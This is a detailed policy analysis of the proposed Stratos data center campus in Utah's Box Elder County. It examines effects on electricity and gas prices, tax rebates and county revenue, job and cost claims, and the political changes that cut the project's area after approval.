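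A utility's fuel costs rise with sales, but it has to pay for its plants and lines however much it sells. A large new customer can therefore lower other customers' rates by sharing those fixed costs, or raise them by forcing the utility to build more plants and lines.

A hypothetical utility sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year. It has $600 million in fixed costs and spends $40 per megawatt-hour on fuel, so it must collect $1 billion, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A new data center then uses another 2 million megawatt-hours a year. The table assumes that all customers pay the same rate and that the household uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month.

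| | Yearly cost ($ million) | Sales (million MWh) | Rate (cents per kWh) | Household's monthly bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the data center | 1,000 | 10 | 10.0 | $90.00 |
| Utility has spare capacity | 1,080 | 12 | 9.0 | $81.00 |
| Utility must build, at $300 million a year | 1,380 | 12 | 11.5 | $103.50 |
| Utility builds, then the data center leaves | 1,300 | 10 | 13.0 | $117.00 |

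The data center pays $60 per megawatt-hour more than the fuel for its electricity costs, or $120 million a year. Other customers gain if the new plants and lines cost less than that per year, and lose if they cost more.

### What Reason's two sources found

The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), a primer for members of Congress, has a short section on prices that relies largely on work by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The analysts found "little evidence" that data centers were affecting rates nationwide as of the end of 2024. Natural gas prices and utilities' spending on the grid had done more to raise rates since 2019.

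The analysts described two regional exceptions. In the area served by PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, rates rose by up to 20% in the summer of 2025, partly because of expected demand from data centers. In North Dakota, rates fell by almost 1 cent per kilowatt-hour between 2019 and 2024, partly because data centers and other large customers shared the fixed costs. They explained the difference by whether utilities had to invest in new equipment, as in the second and third rows of the table.

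Britschgi's other source was The Economist's *The data-centre backlash is brewing in America* (2025), which added data centers to Berkeley Lab's model of retail electricity prices in each state. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, by the lab's Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, had examined influences such as demand, gas prices, wind and solar power, storms and wildfires. The Economist found no link between the data center capacity each state had added and the rise in its bills from 2019 to 2024. Bills in Virginia, which added the most data centers, and in Georgia rose by less than the model projected.

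Both sources build on the same laboratory's research, so they are less independent than they appear. The Economist also warned that "problems may be coming," mainly because of PJM's auctions.

### What a comparison between states can miss

Companies may prefer to build data centers in states where power is cheap and likely to stay cheap. Prices in those states could then look good even if the data centers were pushing them up. A comparison between states also misses any effect they all share, such as a higher national price for gas. And if a data center in Virginia raises wholesale prices throughout PJM, customers in New Jersey pay more too, so Virginia looks no worse by comparison.

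Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), who work for the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute, tackled the first of these problems in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* They needed a factor that influenced where companies built data centers but had no effect of its own on today's power prices, and chose the miles of highway that the 1947 interstate plan gave each state. Telephone and internet companies later laid much of their fiber-optic cable along those highways, and data centers need fast connections.

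By this method, doubling a state's data center capacity lowered residential rates by 3.5%. The average customer lived in a state where capacity grew by about 160% from 2019 to 2024. The researchers estimated that this growth lowered rates by roughly 6%, though compounding the 3.5% per doubling gives nearly 5%. The method works only if the old highway plan is related to electricity prices only through data centers. The researchers controlled for population and economic activity, but highways could still be related to prices in ways they did not measure.

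The researchers also tested for effects on neighboring states and found none. But their data ended in 2024, before PJM's sharpest price increase took effect. They warned that the benefit could weaken if data centers outgrew the supply of affordable new power, or if the expected demand never arrived.

The New Jersey State Policy Lab at Rutgers University (2026) matched 2,277 data centers to ZIP codes in 24 states to test whether residential bills rose when one opened nearby. It found no robust increase from 2014 through 2024. This is evidence against a purely local effect, but utilities usually charge the same residential rate across a wide area, so a data center could raise bills for both a family next door and one 50 miles away.

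More recent data on retail prices still show no general increase. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a second report from the Congressional Research Service, describes a Berkeley Lab update that covers 2019 through 2025. Prices generally fell in the states with the most data center growth, though they rose or held steady in some. Increases elsewhere came mainly from utilities' spending on the grid, mostly to replace old equipment and withstand disasters.

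However, residential rates have risen 33% since 2019, compared with 27% for industrial rates, according to Utility Dive, a trade publication. Watten and his colleagues found no sign that regulators are letting large customers push costs onto households, which could have explained the difference.

### What happened in the mid-Atlantic

PJM pays power plants for the electricity they generate and also for being available when demand peaks. It buys this availability, called capacity, in auctions normally held three years ahead. Every plant whose offer PJM accepts in a given area receives the same price. Extra demand can therefore raise the price of all the capacity PJM buys, including capacity from plants that were already running. PJM buys around 135,000 megawatts, so each additional dollar per megawatt-day costs about $49 million a year.

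For the year that began in June 2024, the price was $28.92 per megawatt-day. It rose more than ninefold the following year, according to Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report by New Jersey's utility regulator. Monitoring Analytics, the company that monitors PJM's markets, has estimated how much data centers added to the cost of each auction since then:

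| Year beginning in June | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost ($ billion) | Due to data centers ($ billion) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | $269.92 | 14.7 | 9.3 | 64% |
| 2026 | $329.17 | 16.1 | 7.3 | 45% |
| 2027 | $333.44 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 40% |
| 2028 | $325.00 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 38% |

The prices are from Lahvis and colleagues. The costs for the first two years are calculated from the monitor's other figures, including the 82.1% that Monitoring Analytics (2026) said data centers had added to the auction for 2026. Utility Dive reported the costs for 2027 and 2028 and the four-year total of $29.4 billion.

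The falling share doesn't mean data centers matter less. PJM has capped the price since the auction for 2026, which would have cost $3.2 billion more without the cap, Utility Dive reported. Data centers also accounted for nearly 5,100 of the roughly 5,250 megawatts that PJM added to its peak demand forecast for 2027 (PJM, 2025).

The monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the cost for 2027 to data centers, including $6.2 billion to ones that companies had not yet built at the time of the auction. Customers will have to pay for the capacity even if some of those projects never open.

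The monitor compares the actual auction with one in which data centers add no demand. This measures the immediate effect well but may overstate the long-run effect, because without data centers, lower prices might have led some owners to close old plants, which would have pushed prices back up. Still, E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a consultants' study funded by the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, reached a similar conclusion. According to Energy Central's *Are Data Centers Driving Up Electricity Rates?*, it attributed about half of the recent increase in capacity costs to load growth, including data centers, and the rest to plant closures, changes to the auction rules and other limits on supply.

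### From wholesale prices to household bills

A ninefold increase in the capacity price raises electricity bills by less than ninefold. As PJM (2026) noted when it announced its latest auction, capacity is only part of the wholesale cost of power, and wholesale costs are only part of a retail bill. Utility Dive reported that wholesale power in PJM cost a total of $67 billion in 2025, 54% more than the year before. In New Jersey, average bills rose by 17% to 20%.

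That is still a large increase for a household, but only some of it is due to data centers. The $29.4 billion attributed to them is about $113 a year for each of the 65 million people PJM serves. Businesses, including the data centers themselves, pay much of that, so the average household pays less than $113 per person.

State rules affect who pays. New Jersey buys its power through PJM's markets, so its customers are fully exposed to the auction price. Virginia's largest utility, Dominion, owns many of its own plants and earns more from them when capacity prices rise, which can offset part of what it pays. This may help explain why Virginia looks good in state comparisons even though its data centers add heavily to demand across PJM.

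Britschgi's emphasis on the national result was fair for the years up to 2024. By May 2026, that result was a poor guide to the PJM region, where about one in five Americans live and customers had been paying the higher capacity price for almost a year.

### How much could bills rise by 2030?

Lawson and colleagues cite two studies that model the effect of future data centers and cryptocurrency mines. One, led by North Carolina State University, projects that they could raise average electricity costs nationally by 6% to 29% by 2030, and by up to 57% in some regions. The other, led by Carnegie Mellon University, projects an 8% rise in the cost of generating power.

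These are increases in the cost of producing power, so household bills wouldn't necessarily rise by the same percentage. If generation made up half of the $90 bill in the earlier example, a 6% to 29% increase would add $2.70 to $13 a month.

The projections depend on how many data centers companies build. A federal study projects that data centers will use between 521 and 843 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 192 in 2024. But Goldman Sachs expects only 50% to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year or two to open on time. If utilities expand to serve data centers that never open, their other customers could have to pay for the expansion, as in the last row of the first table. The Economist quoted Peter Hubbard, then a candidate for Georgia's utility commission, who feared that customers would be "left holding the bag."

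### Who pays for the new equipment?

Regulators can put data centers in a separate class of customers and charge them for the equipment they need. In the invented example, the data center would pay the extra $300 million a year plus its fuel, and everyone else's rate would stay at 10 cents. A long contract with a minimum payment would protect other customers if the data center closed early. Virginia created a rate class for customers that use 25 megawatts or more, according to Brookings' *Confronting and addressing rising energy bills linked to data centers*. Georgia's commission now requires longer-term guarantees from large users.

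Consultants at E3 (2026) studied the new Virginia rate and argued that data centers can help hold down other customers' rates if the grid has spare capacity and the contract terms are good. But regulators still have to decide which costs a data center has caused. Fortune (2026) reported that Oregon passed a law to protect smaller customers, and that a consumer group is fighting the state's largest utility over how to apply it. Some consumer advocates also want tech companies to pay for the higher gas prices their demand causes.

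A special rate also does little to hold down prices in a capacity auction like PJM's. A data center could pay for every wire and substation it needs and still raise the price of capacity for everyone else. To prevent that, it has to add new power plants or use less power when supplies are tight.

Texas has the clearest result so far from the second approach. Forecast peak demand there for summer 2026 was 3.7 GW lower than a year earlier, because grid operators could cut power to more data centers in an emergency. Lower peaks mean fewer new power plants, but the forecast doesn't yet show that Texans' bills fell. Some companies resist such terms. Google has said there are limits to how flexible it can be, because hospitals and other customers rely on its services.

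At the White House on 4 March 2026, tech executives pledged to "build, bring or buy" their own power so that Americans' bills would not rise, according to The Economist's *Were it not for data centres, prices might be even higher* (2026). Lawson and colleagues cite an industry count in which a quarter of planned data center capacity would rely on its own power plants. Only 2.2% of that on-site power was running by mid-2026. It is too early to know whether the pledge or the new rates will protect households. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a review from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, concludes that future prices will depend heavily on how well governments and companies carry out these policies.

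### Could Stratos raise bills in Utah?

The Utah Governor's Office said the campus would not raise other people's bills because it would produce all of its power on site. That is right about the direct effect. If the campus stays off the grid, Utah's utilities won't have to build anything for it, and Utah has no capacity auction like PJM's. But the campus also wouldn't help pay the grid's fixed costs, so Utahns would miss the savings that North Dakotans got when new customers shared those costs.

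Stratos would still buy gas in the same market as everyone else. Most Utah households heat with gas, and utilities burn it to make electricity. Even at 9 GW, efficient turbines would use a little over 1% of U.S. gas production, and the first phase would use about a sixth of that. That demand is unlikely to change the national price much by itself.

Many such campuses together could raise the price of natural gas. Federal forecasters expect gas use to grow most at power plants through 2050, mainly because of data centers. Watten and his colleagues left gas prices out of their estimate, though they thought the effect was probably small. If turbines use as much fuel as Utah Clean Energy estimates for efficient models, an increase of 50 cents per thousand cubic feet would add about 0.28 cents to the cost of generating a kilowatt-hour. That would be about $2.50 a month for a household that used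 900 kilowatt-hours, all from gas. Other causes, such as growing exports of liquefied natural gas, may well raise the price by more.

The regional effect could be larger because the campus would rely on a single pipeline. With efficient turbines, the first phase would use about 13% of the Ruby Pipeline's capacity, and the full 7.5 GW campus would use about two-thirds. Ruby has had unused capacity, and its former owner put it into bankruptcy in 2022 after many shipping contracts expired. A new customer could help cover the pipeline's fixed costs, much as a data center can on a grid with spare capacity. At full size, though, Stratos could force West Coast utilities to compete for the remaining capacity. Utilities with long-term contracts would have some protection until those contracts expired.

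Even an off-grid campus competes with utilities for equipment. Lahvis and colleagues report that high global demand has made gas plants significantly more expensive to build, and The Economist found waits of 120 weeks or more for some grid equipment. If Stratos's order raised the price a Utah utility paid for its next turbine, the utility's customers would eventually pay the increase through their rates.

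A later grid connection would make the governor's answer much less certain. If the campus only sold its surplus power, it might lower costs for other Utahns. But if it could also draw power, the grid would become its backup. If all the plants for the first phase failed at once, the campus could suddenly need up to 1.5 GW, more than a third of Utah's average use. A utility that promised to supply that power would have to keep plants and lines ready to deliver it.

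Utah has some protection against this. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2025) lists Utah among the states that make it easier for data centers to buy off-grid power and that let utilities limit service in certain cases. If Stratos asked for backup power, the effect on households would depend on whether Utah's regulators made the campus pay the full cost of keeping that power available.

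## What would the county and the economy gain?

An off-grid campus wouldn't help Utahns pay for their power lines, so the local case for Stratos depends on taxes and jobs. Rick Ellis, a resident who spoke at the county's meeting on 22 April, had heard the sales pitch but wanted to "make darn sure that it benefits us," according to KPCW's *MIDA, ‘Shark Tank’ Kevin O’Leary announce new data center project area* (2026).

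### Which promises are contractual?

| Promise | Amount | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advance payments | $16.2 million over three years | Contractual, but payments start with the first building permit |
| County revenue, first phase | About $30 million a year | The contract covers the tax terms; the amount is a projection |
| County revenue, full size | Up to $108 million a year | Projection |
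| Construction jobs | About 4,000 | Projection |
| Permanent jobs | 2,000 | Projection, with no known penalty for a shortfall |

According to MIDA's draft minutes, Paul Morris told the board that the county would receive a "minimum" of $30 million in the first phase. The Utah Governor's Office says only that the county "is expected to receive" that amount. The money would come from taxes on energy and sales, so the county would get none of it if the campus isn't built.

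Adam Long, the county's outside lawyer, said the county had tried to lock in its revenue in case the state changes its tax laws, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Here’s how much Box Elder County owes lawyers who helped* (2026). That protection wouldn't help if the campus turned out smaller than planned or opened years late.

The job promise is weaker. The Governor's Office wrote that the developer "has committed to a projected 2,000 permanent jobs" for county residents, which leaves unclear whether the number is a commitment or a forecast. According to an anonymous website that summarizes the county's April meetings, Commissioner Perry asked what would happen if the jobs didn't appear, and nobody described a penalty. The 2,000 also includes possible factory jobs. Morris told MIDA's board that it would negotiate tax incentives for manufacturers separately, so those jobs depend on deals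 that haven't been made yet.

### Who would get the taxes?

Normally in Utah, the owner of a new building pays property tax every year, and the county, the school district and other local bodies each take a share. At Stratos, most of that tax would go back to the developer, according to *The Stratos / "Wonder Valley" 9 GW Data Center Proposal* (2026), a briefing for people who wanted to comment on the project. Byron's *Table for 1%, Your Permit Is Ready* gives the same rebates.

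| Tax | Terms at Stratos | Who gets the money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Property tax on land and buildings | 0.927% a year | 80% to the developer, 20% to local bodies |
| Property tax on servers and other equipment | Full rebate | Developer |
| Energy tax | 0.5% | County |
| Sales tax on qualifying equipment | Exempt | Nobody pays it |

According to the Utah Legislature, the state offers the sales tax exemption to any data center of at least 150,000 square feet, not just Stratos.

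Suppose the developer constructs buildings worth $1 billion and a tenant fills them with servers worth $3 billion. At 0.927%, the tax on the buildings is $9.27 million a year. The developer gets back $7.42 million, and local bodies share $1.85 million. The tax on the servers would be $27.8 million, assuming the same rate, but the rebate cancels all of it. Local bodies therefore keep about 5% of the $37.1 million that the developer and tenant would otherwise pay.

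Schools would get only part of that 5%. If its levy made up half of the total rate, the school district would receive about $930,000 a year in this example. The Governor's Office says the county could also spend some of its own new revenue on schools, but that would be up to the commissioners. The district would still collect more than it does from ranchland, but whether it came out ahead would depend on how many new workers brought children.

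Loudoun County, the main success story in Britschgi's cover article, is a poor guide to Stratos. Loudoun gets most of its data center revenue by taxing computer equipment, and MIDA agreed to rebate that tax in full for Stratos.

The county would instead rely on energy and sales taxes. If electricity is worth $60 per megawatt-hour, a 3 GW first phase running all year would use about $1.6 billion worth, and the 0.5% energy tax would raise $7.9 million. Most of the $30 million would therefore have to come from sales tax. At the 6% that MIDA could have charged, the energy tax alone would raise about $95 million. According to the website's summary, when Commissioner Vincent asked how MIDA had arrived at the incentives, MIDA's representatives pointed to the expected revenue but gave no formula.

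### How much is that for each resident?

The revenue estimates date from April, before the developer cut the first phase from 3 GW to 1.5 GW and the whole campus from 9 GW to 7.5 GW. If revenue falls in proportion to power, the county would get considerably less than estimated. The table uses a population of 60,000.

| | County revenue per year | Per resident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First phase, 3 GW | $30 million | $500 |
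| First phase, 1.5 GW | $15 million | $250 |
| Full size, 9 GW | $108 million | $1,800 |
| Full size, 7.5 GW | $90 million | $1,500 |

The smaller first phase won't matter to the county if the $30 million is a guaranteed minimum. But if the figure is a forecast, the county may have based its approval on twice the revenue it will receive in the early years.

Even the lower figures are large for a rural county. One commissioner said at the 27 April meeting that property taxes in Box Elder County total $76 million a year, which the county, schools and other local bodies share. The land now produces very little tax, so even a small share of the taxes from a huge campus could be a big gain.

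Supporters add that data centers need few public services once they are running. The county's request for advance payments gives some idea of the cost. Most of the money was for emergency services, but the request also included $625,000 for a project manager and $300,000 for lobbying help. If services still cost $5.4 million a year after construction, a 1.5 GW first phase would leave the county about $9.6 million, or $160 per resident.

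The bigger danger is that the county will have to pay for services before the revenue arrives. Anne Hansen, the county's deputy attorney, wrote to MIDA that future revenue could not "justify present unfunded obligations," The Salt Lake Tribune reported. The advance payments address this, and Long said the county also negotiated limits on housing. Development along the highway can't begin until the developer has built a set amount of data center capacity. Without that condition, the county might have had to serve new homes and shops without any tax revenue from a data center.

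Wasatch County has had a good experience with MIDA. Its manager, Justin Grabau, told Knox and Cabrera that the biggest effect of MIDA's Deer Valley project was more tax income. But that project is a ski hotel on 14.5 acres, and its revenue doesn't depend on demand for AI.

### Are 2,000 permanent jobs realistic?

A total of 2,000 jobs would be 0.22 per megawatt at 9 GW, or 0.27 at 7.5 GW. If the first phase hired at the same rate, it would employ about 400 people.

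Critics of data centers include the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. It argues in *The Problem of Data Centers* that a data center may need only a few dozen workers, some of them temporary, and that electricians often travel from one construction site to the next. It also cites an Indiana utility's finding that data centers create 100 times fewer jobs per unit of power than other industries. A company planning a data center in Nevada promised the state just 10 new jobs by 2030, according to the Nevada Governor's Office of Economic Development's *PR TX 1 LLC Board Packet* (2025).

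The New Republic cited this record as a reason to doubt O'Leary's figure of 2,000 jobs. But Stratos would be dozens of data centers plus some of the country's largest power plants. If every 100 megawatts of data center capacity needed 50 workers, roughly the staff of one large building in Britschgi's cover story, 7.5 gigawatts would need 3,750. The real number could be well below that, because newer buildings use much more power without needing many more people. On this rough estimate, 2,000 jobs is believable for the finished campus.

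County residents are less likely to fill all the jobs. About half of the county's people are probably in the workforce, so filling 2,000 jobs locally would take one in 15 workers. Many of the electricians, technicians and plant operators would have to come from elsewhere or leave other local employers.

Jobs per megawatt is also a harsh measure for a campus that makes its own power, since the electricity wouldn't otherwise go to a local factory. Stratos would employ far more people than the ranches there now, but most of those jobs would come only if someone paid for the later phases.

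### Does Stratos cost $1 billion or $100 billion?

Reports have put the project's cost at both $1 billion and $100 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez used the larger figure. The smaller one can't be the cost of the whole campus. Gas plants cost at least $1 million per megawatt to build, and lately often twice that, so 9 GW of them would cost $9 billion or more, not including servers. A billion dollars might cover land, design work, equipment deposits and some early construction.

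The $100 billion figure is about $11 million per megawatt. O'Leary's sister project in Alberta, which KPCW reports at $70 billion, comes to $9.3 million per megawatt. These amounts could reasonably cover buildings, cooling and electrical equipment, and perhaps some of the power plants, but not the AI chips. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has put the cost of a complete AI data center at $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the 1.5 GW first phase would cost $75 billion to $90 billion, and the full campus around $400 billion.

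The total depends heavily on what it includes, as another Utah project shows. New Project Media's *Utah awards up to USD 172m in incentives* describes Creekstone Energy's campus in Millard County as a $17 billion, 10 GW project. That is $1.7 million per megawatt, about enough to build only the power plants.

### Who would pay for it?

A project this size needs outside investors, lenders and tenants. O'Leary Digital was still raising capital after the county's vote, and by the summer it had no tenant.

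The missing tenant matters because of how developers finance these projects. In a business known as "powered land," a company finds a site, gets an option to buy it, and arranges fuel, water, permits and tax terms. A cloud company will pay far more for a site where it can start building soon than for empty ranchland. The developer can sell the prepared land, lease it, or construct buildings and rent them out.

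A long lease with a company like Microsoft or Amazon also lets the owner borrow, because the rent can repay the loan. At $11 million per megawatt, the first phase would cost nearly $17 billion, not counting chips, and few lenders would risk that much on a campus with no tenant. To earn 10% a year on that cost, the owner would need about $1.7 billion in annual rent after expenses.

Stratos fits this pattern closely. The developer obtained a tax deal, exclusive development rights and the landowners' consent before it owned the land or named a customer. Developers normally work in this order because tenants often insist on secrecy and want to see permits before they commit, so it doesn't show that the project is a bluff. But it means the approvals were valuable to the developer even if nobody ever builds 7.5 GW. Depending on the contracts, O'Leary and his partners might profit by selling the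 prepared site, while the county's $108 million depends on someone running an enormous campus.

The New Republic presented Stratos as a warning to investors, who could lose their money if public opposition stopped a project they had backed. A News From The States commentary called the plan "smoke and mirrors" and recalled O'Leary's connection to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. That connection is a reason to check his claims, but it has little bearing on whether a cloud company would want this site.

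The county has some protection if the financing fails. The developer must buy the land before its agreement with MIDA takes effect, and the public isn't paying for the plants. But a half-finished campus would be worse for the county than none, because the county would have provided services to thousands of construction workers without getting the revenue it expected.

### How important are data centers to the economy?

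Britschgi defended data centers partly by citing their "extreme economic importance." Early in 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta were planning to invest roughly $650 billion that year, mostly in data centers and chips. That equals about 2% of the American economy, although some of the money goes abroad.

His claim that data centers accounted for nearly all recent economic growth resembles a calculation by Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama. Furman found that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. This category includes ordinary office computers and software as well as data centers.

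The 92% figure also overstates how much the boom added to American production. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. If a company spends $10 billion on servers and $7 billion of that pays for imported parts, investment rises by $10 billion but GDP rises by only $3 billion. Growth would not have stopped without the boom, either. Furman noted that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, which would have helped other industries grow.

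Construction spending is a poor measure of importance because building a data center adds to GDP before anyone uses it. The lasting benefit comes from what people do with the computing. AI Now doubts that this will justify the cost, citing an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that the industry will need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to make the investment profitable. AI companies' sales have grown many times over since then, which makes the institute's claim that demand is speculative much less convincing, although sales are still far below $2 trillion.

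Britschgi is right that modern life depends on data centers. Banks, hospitals and phones would stop working properly without them. But this shows the value of data centers as a whole, not the value of the one Box Elder County was deciding about.

### Does it matter whether this one is in Utah?

If the county had refused and the developer had given up, a future tenant would probably have built somewhere else, and the country would have lost only the difference in value between the two sites. If the next-best site made a $100 billion campus 3% more expensive, for example, the refusal would have cost the country $3 billion, plus any economic losses from delay. Box Elder County, though, would have lost nearly all the tax revenue and avoided nearly all the pollution.

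MIDA's arguments suggest that the project could have gone elsewhere. Its representatives told the commissioners that they had to hurry because other states were competing for the project and power equipment was scarce. Utah has at least two other campuses of this kind under development.

Britschgi's argument gets stronger as more counties refuse data centers. One refusal does the country little harm, but if hundreds of counties refuse, companies will run out of good sites and have to accept slower or more expensive ones. Each county still has a reason to leave the burden of hosting to others. Paying host counties better would help, so returning most of the property tax to the developer makes the problem worse.

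Competition between states also raises tax breaks without creating many more data centers. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026) reports a University of Georgia estimate that 70% of Georgia's data center projects would likely have come without the state's incentives. The newspaper also reported that Microsoft would stop seeking local tax breaks.

AI Now makes a similar case nationally. It cites research by Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, which found that at least 10 states lose more than $100 million a year to data center tax breaks, and that Texas lost over $1 billion in 2025. The few states that have measured the return found that they lost between 52 and 70 cents of every dollar they gave up. Oregon's Crook County gave companies $29 million in property tax exemptions in 2024, while Meta, which has data centers there, donated about $2 million to the county's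 schools over a decade.

These figures measure what governments lose, but a tax break can cost a state money and still benefit the county that gets the building. They are also hard to apply to Stratos, since nobody knows the smallest incentive that would have attracted it. For comparison, Utah will return half of Creekstone's new state taxes over 20 years, up to $172 million, and only after the company has produced the revenue. The Stratos rebates cover local property taxes instead, but returning 80% or 100% leaves the public with a much smaller share than returning half.

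Supporters reply that the important competition is with China. Stuart Adams, who chaired MIDA's board, called AI an "arms race" and said the country that controls it "will control the world." O'Leary told the board that Utah would show Americans how to compete. Wright (2026) made this argument in the University of Utah's student newspaper, in *Resisting data centers means capitulating to our enemies*. Utah Business' *MIDA board, Box Elder commission approve Stratos project area* (2026) presented the approval as strengthening the country's energy capacity and security.

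This is a serious argument for building data centers quickly somewhere in the United States or an allied country. It supports choosing the Hansel Valley only if good sites are scarce or the campus could open sooner there than elsewhere. The valley's advantages include the pipeline, willing sellers and few neighbors, but a campus with no named tenant, air permit or approved water right may not be the quickest way to get more computing. If the whole country would benefit from winning the race, that is a reason for national taxpayers to compensate Box Elder County rather than for its schools to go without the revenue.

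## What did opponents change in Utah after the vote?

Within a month of the county's vote, politicians who had promoted Stratos were demanding changes to it. By the end of June, three of the officials who had approved it had lost their primaries. The project survived, although it now officially covers much less land.

### Governor Cox changes his position

In late April, Governor Cox called the complaints about a rushed process "the dumbest thing ever," according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah Gov. Cox issues order to protect Great Salt Lake, air quality* (2026). In May he admitted that the way officials had announced the project was "not good" and said his office and the legislature should be more involved in such decisions. "I seek to do better," he told reporters, according to KUER's *Read Gov. Cox’s exec order for higher Utah data center development standards* (2026).

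On 29 May, Governor Cox signed an executive order on large data centers. He acknowledged that he was responding to public pressure, according to KSL's *Cox signs new order for data center development after public outcry*, so the protests almost certainly led to the order. But he hadn't turned against Stratos. He said he shared people's concerns but would have opposed the project from the beginning if he had been worried about the lake.

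In the order *Establishing a Higher Bar for Data Center Development in Utah*, Cox (2026) directed state agencies to follow eight principles. Agencies must ensure that water consumption doesn't increase, protect electricity customers, avoid affecting areas that already violate air standards, and give the public thorough opportunities to comment. They must also promote jobs in rural Utah and help the state lead on "pro-human" AI. Cox didn't rank the principles, so an agency could cite the order for or against a project like Stratos.

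The order has little legal force. State regulators already had to enforce federal air and water laws, which require public comment, and Cox conceded that he had given them no additional authority. He listed MIDA, which controls land use at Stratos, among the outside bodies that agencies should coordinate with, so the order's principles don't bind it. The water principle does apply to the state engineer's department, but the engineer still has to decide the ranch's application under Utah's water statutes, which an executive order can't change.

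Cox described the order as "doubling down" on his 2022 suspension of new water rights near the lake. The Salt Lake Tribune pointed out that the Hansel Valley appears to be in a part of the western desert that he had exempted from the suspension. When reporters asked him why, he said it was "like three years ago" and that he would have to go back and look. The exemption doesn't affect the ranch's application, which is to reuse an existing right, but it may let the developer request new rights as well.

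Cox set no limit on power in the order either. The 1.5 GW limit on the first phase comes from O'Leary Digital's chief executive, Paul Palandjian, who told KSL in October that the company had incorporated the governor's feedback from May. The limit is half of the 3 GW that MIDA's board heard about in April. But according to Roth, the developer's June drawings showed only a 1 GW gas plant and a 0.5 GW data center in the first phase. So the October limit allows a larger power plant than the June drawings did, unless the 1.5 GW is the sum of those two figures. The limit also doesn't restrict how soon the developer can propose a second phase.

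After receiving many requests for information about MIDA, the state auditor's office published an online dashboard of the agency's finances and projects.

### How much did O'Leary agree to cut?

Stuart Adams, president of the state Senate, was in a more awkward position than Cox. He chaired the MIDA board that had unanimously approved Stratos. He was also running for reelection against two Republican challengers, according to Salt Lake Magazine's *O’Leary Agrees to Cut Stratos Data Center Area in Half* (2026). On 1 June, five weeks after the board's vote and three weeks before the primary, he sent O'Leary a public letter of demands.

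Adams (2026) wanted the project area to shrink by at least 75%, from 40,000 acres to about 10,000. He also told the developer to:

- use no more water than it reasonably needed, and treat any excess and send it to the Great Salt Lake
- sign a conservation agreement with the Utah Department of Natural Resources
- capture waste heat and provide independent scientific and engineering studies
- use the best available technology to meet or exceed environmental standards
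- help create a public website with all the information on future approvals

He wanted these conditions in the final agreements before anyone signed them. None of them limited the project's power.

Adams cited "public feedback" as a reason for the demands in a statement released with the letter, *President Adams Calls for 75% Reduction in Proposed Data Center Project Area* (Utah Senate, 2026). O'Leary first told The Salt Lake Tribune that he wasn't backing down. According to KVNU's *Celebrity investor Kevin O'Leary responds to outrageous demands by Utah Senate president*, he called many of the demands typical attempts to deflect political heat and said his company would have accepted them anyway during the state's review. Two days after the letter, he told NBC News that he was willing to shrink the project. "I have no choice," he said, a remark also quoted in Fox Business' *Kevin O'Leary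 says Utah AI data center project will shrink*.

In his formal answer to Adams on 4 June, O'Leary agreed to remove 19,430 acres around Locomotive Springs and another 620 acres near the highway (Nielsen, 2026, *Changing the plan*). He would also keep most of the remaining land as open space, which he said would bring the built area in line with what Adams wanted.

Reports that the project shrank by half and reports that it shrank by three quarters are both based on this offer. O'Leary agreed to remove 20,050 of the original 40,692 acres, or 49%. Adams announced that O'Leary had accepted all his conditions and cut the project's "overall effective size" by 75%, according to the Utah Senate's *O’Leary Concedes to President Adams’ Demands* (2026). He got that figure by comparing the 10,000 acres the developer now expected to build on with the entire original area, which also included a lot of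 open land.

The built area may hardly have changed. In May, Palandjian said the finished campus would cover 10,000 to 13,000 acres, but didn't say whether that included the power plants, according to KSL's *Kevin O'Leary agrees to dramatically cut Box Elder County data center project*. In June, he said the data centers and power plants together would cover around 10,000 acres. Brenna Williams, who had attended the May meeting and now belonged to the opposition group Box Elder Accountability Referendum (BEAR), called the announcement "excellent performance art" and thought it had been the plan all along.

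| | At the time of the vote | After the changes | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project area (acres) | 40,692 | 20,642 | 49% |
| Built area (acres) | 10,000–13,000 | About 10,000 | 0–23% |
| Power at full size (GW) | 7.5–9 | 7.5 | 0–17% |
| Power in first phase (GW) | 3 | 1.5 | 50% |

The 17% cut in power, to 7.5 GW, is also smaller than it seems, because 7.5 GW was already the low estimate at the time of the vote and the figure in the ranch's first water application. KSL reported in October that the total could still eventually reach 9 GW. Halving the project area does little to reduce pollution, heat or gas use, because these depend on how much power the plants generate.

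The schedule changed more. The developer's drawings show 55 data center buildings in six phases, with completion in 30 years instead of about ten. If the company keeps to that schedule, most of the pollution will come much later than residents feared in May, and regulators will have more chances to respond to problems in the early phases.

O'Leary told KSL that the original area was so large because the company didn't know which power sources it would use in the future. With less land, it has fewer options. Solar farms typically need five to ten acres per megawatt, so panels on 10,000 acres would produce 1 to 2 GW in full sun and perhaps a quarter of that on average. That land would no longer be open for wildlife and grazing. By demanding a smaller site, Adams may have made it harder for the campus to replace gas with solar power.

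The location of the land removed from the project is probably the most useful part of the deal. O'Leary said he was giving up the larger tract because of the Locomotive Springs wildlife area just south of it. Keeping construction away should spare the birds there some noise and light, but the project would still take its water from a stream near the springs.

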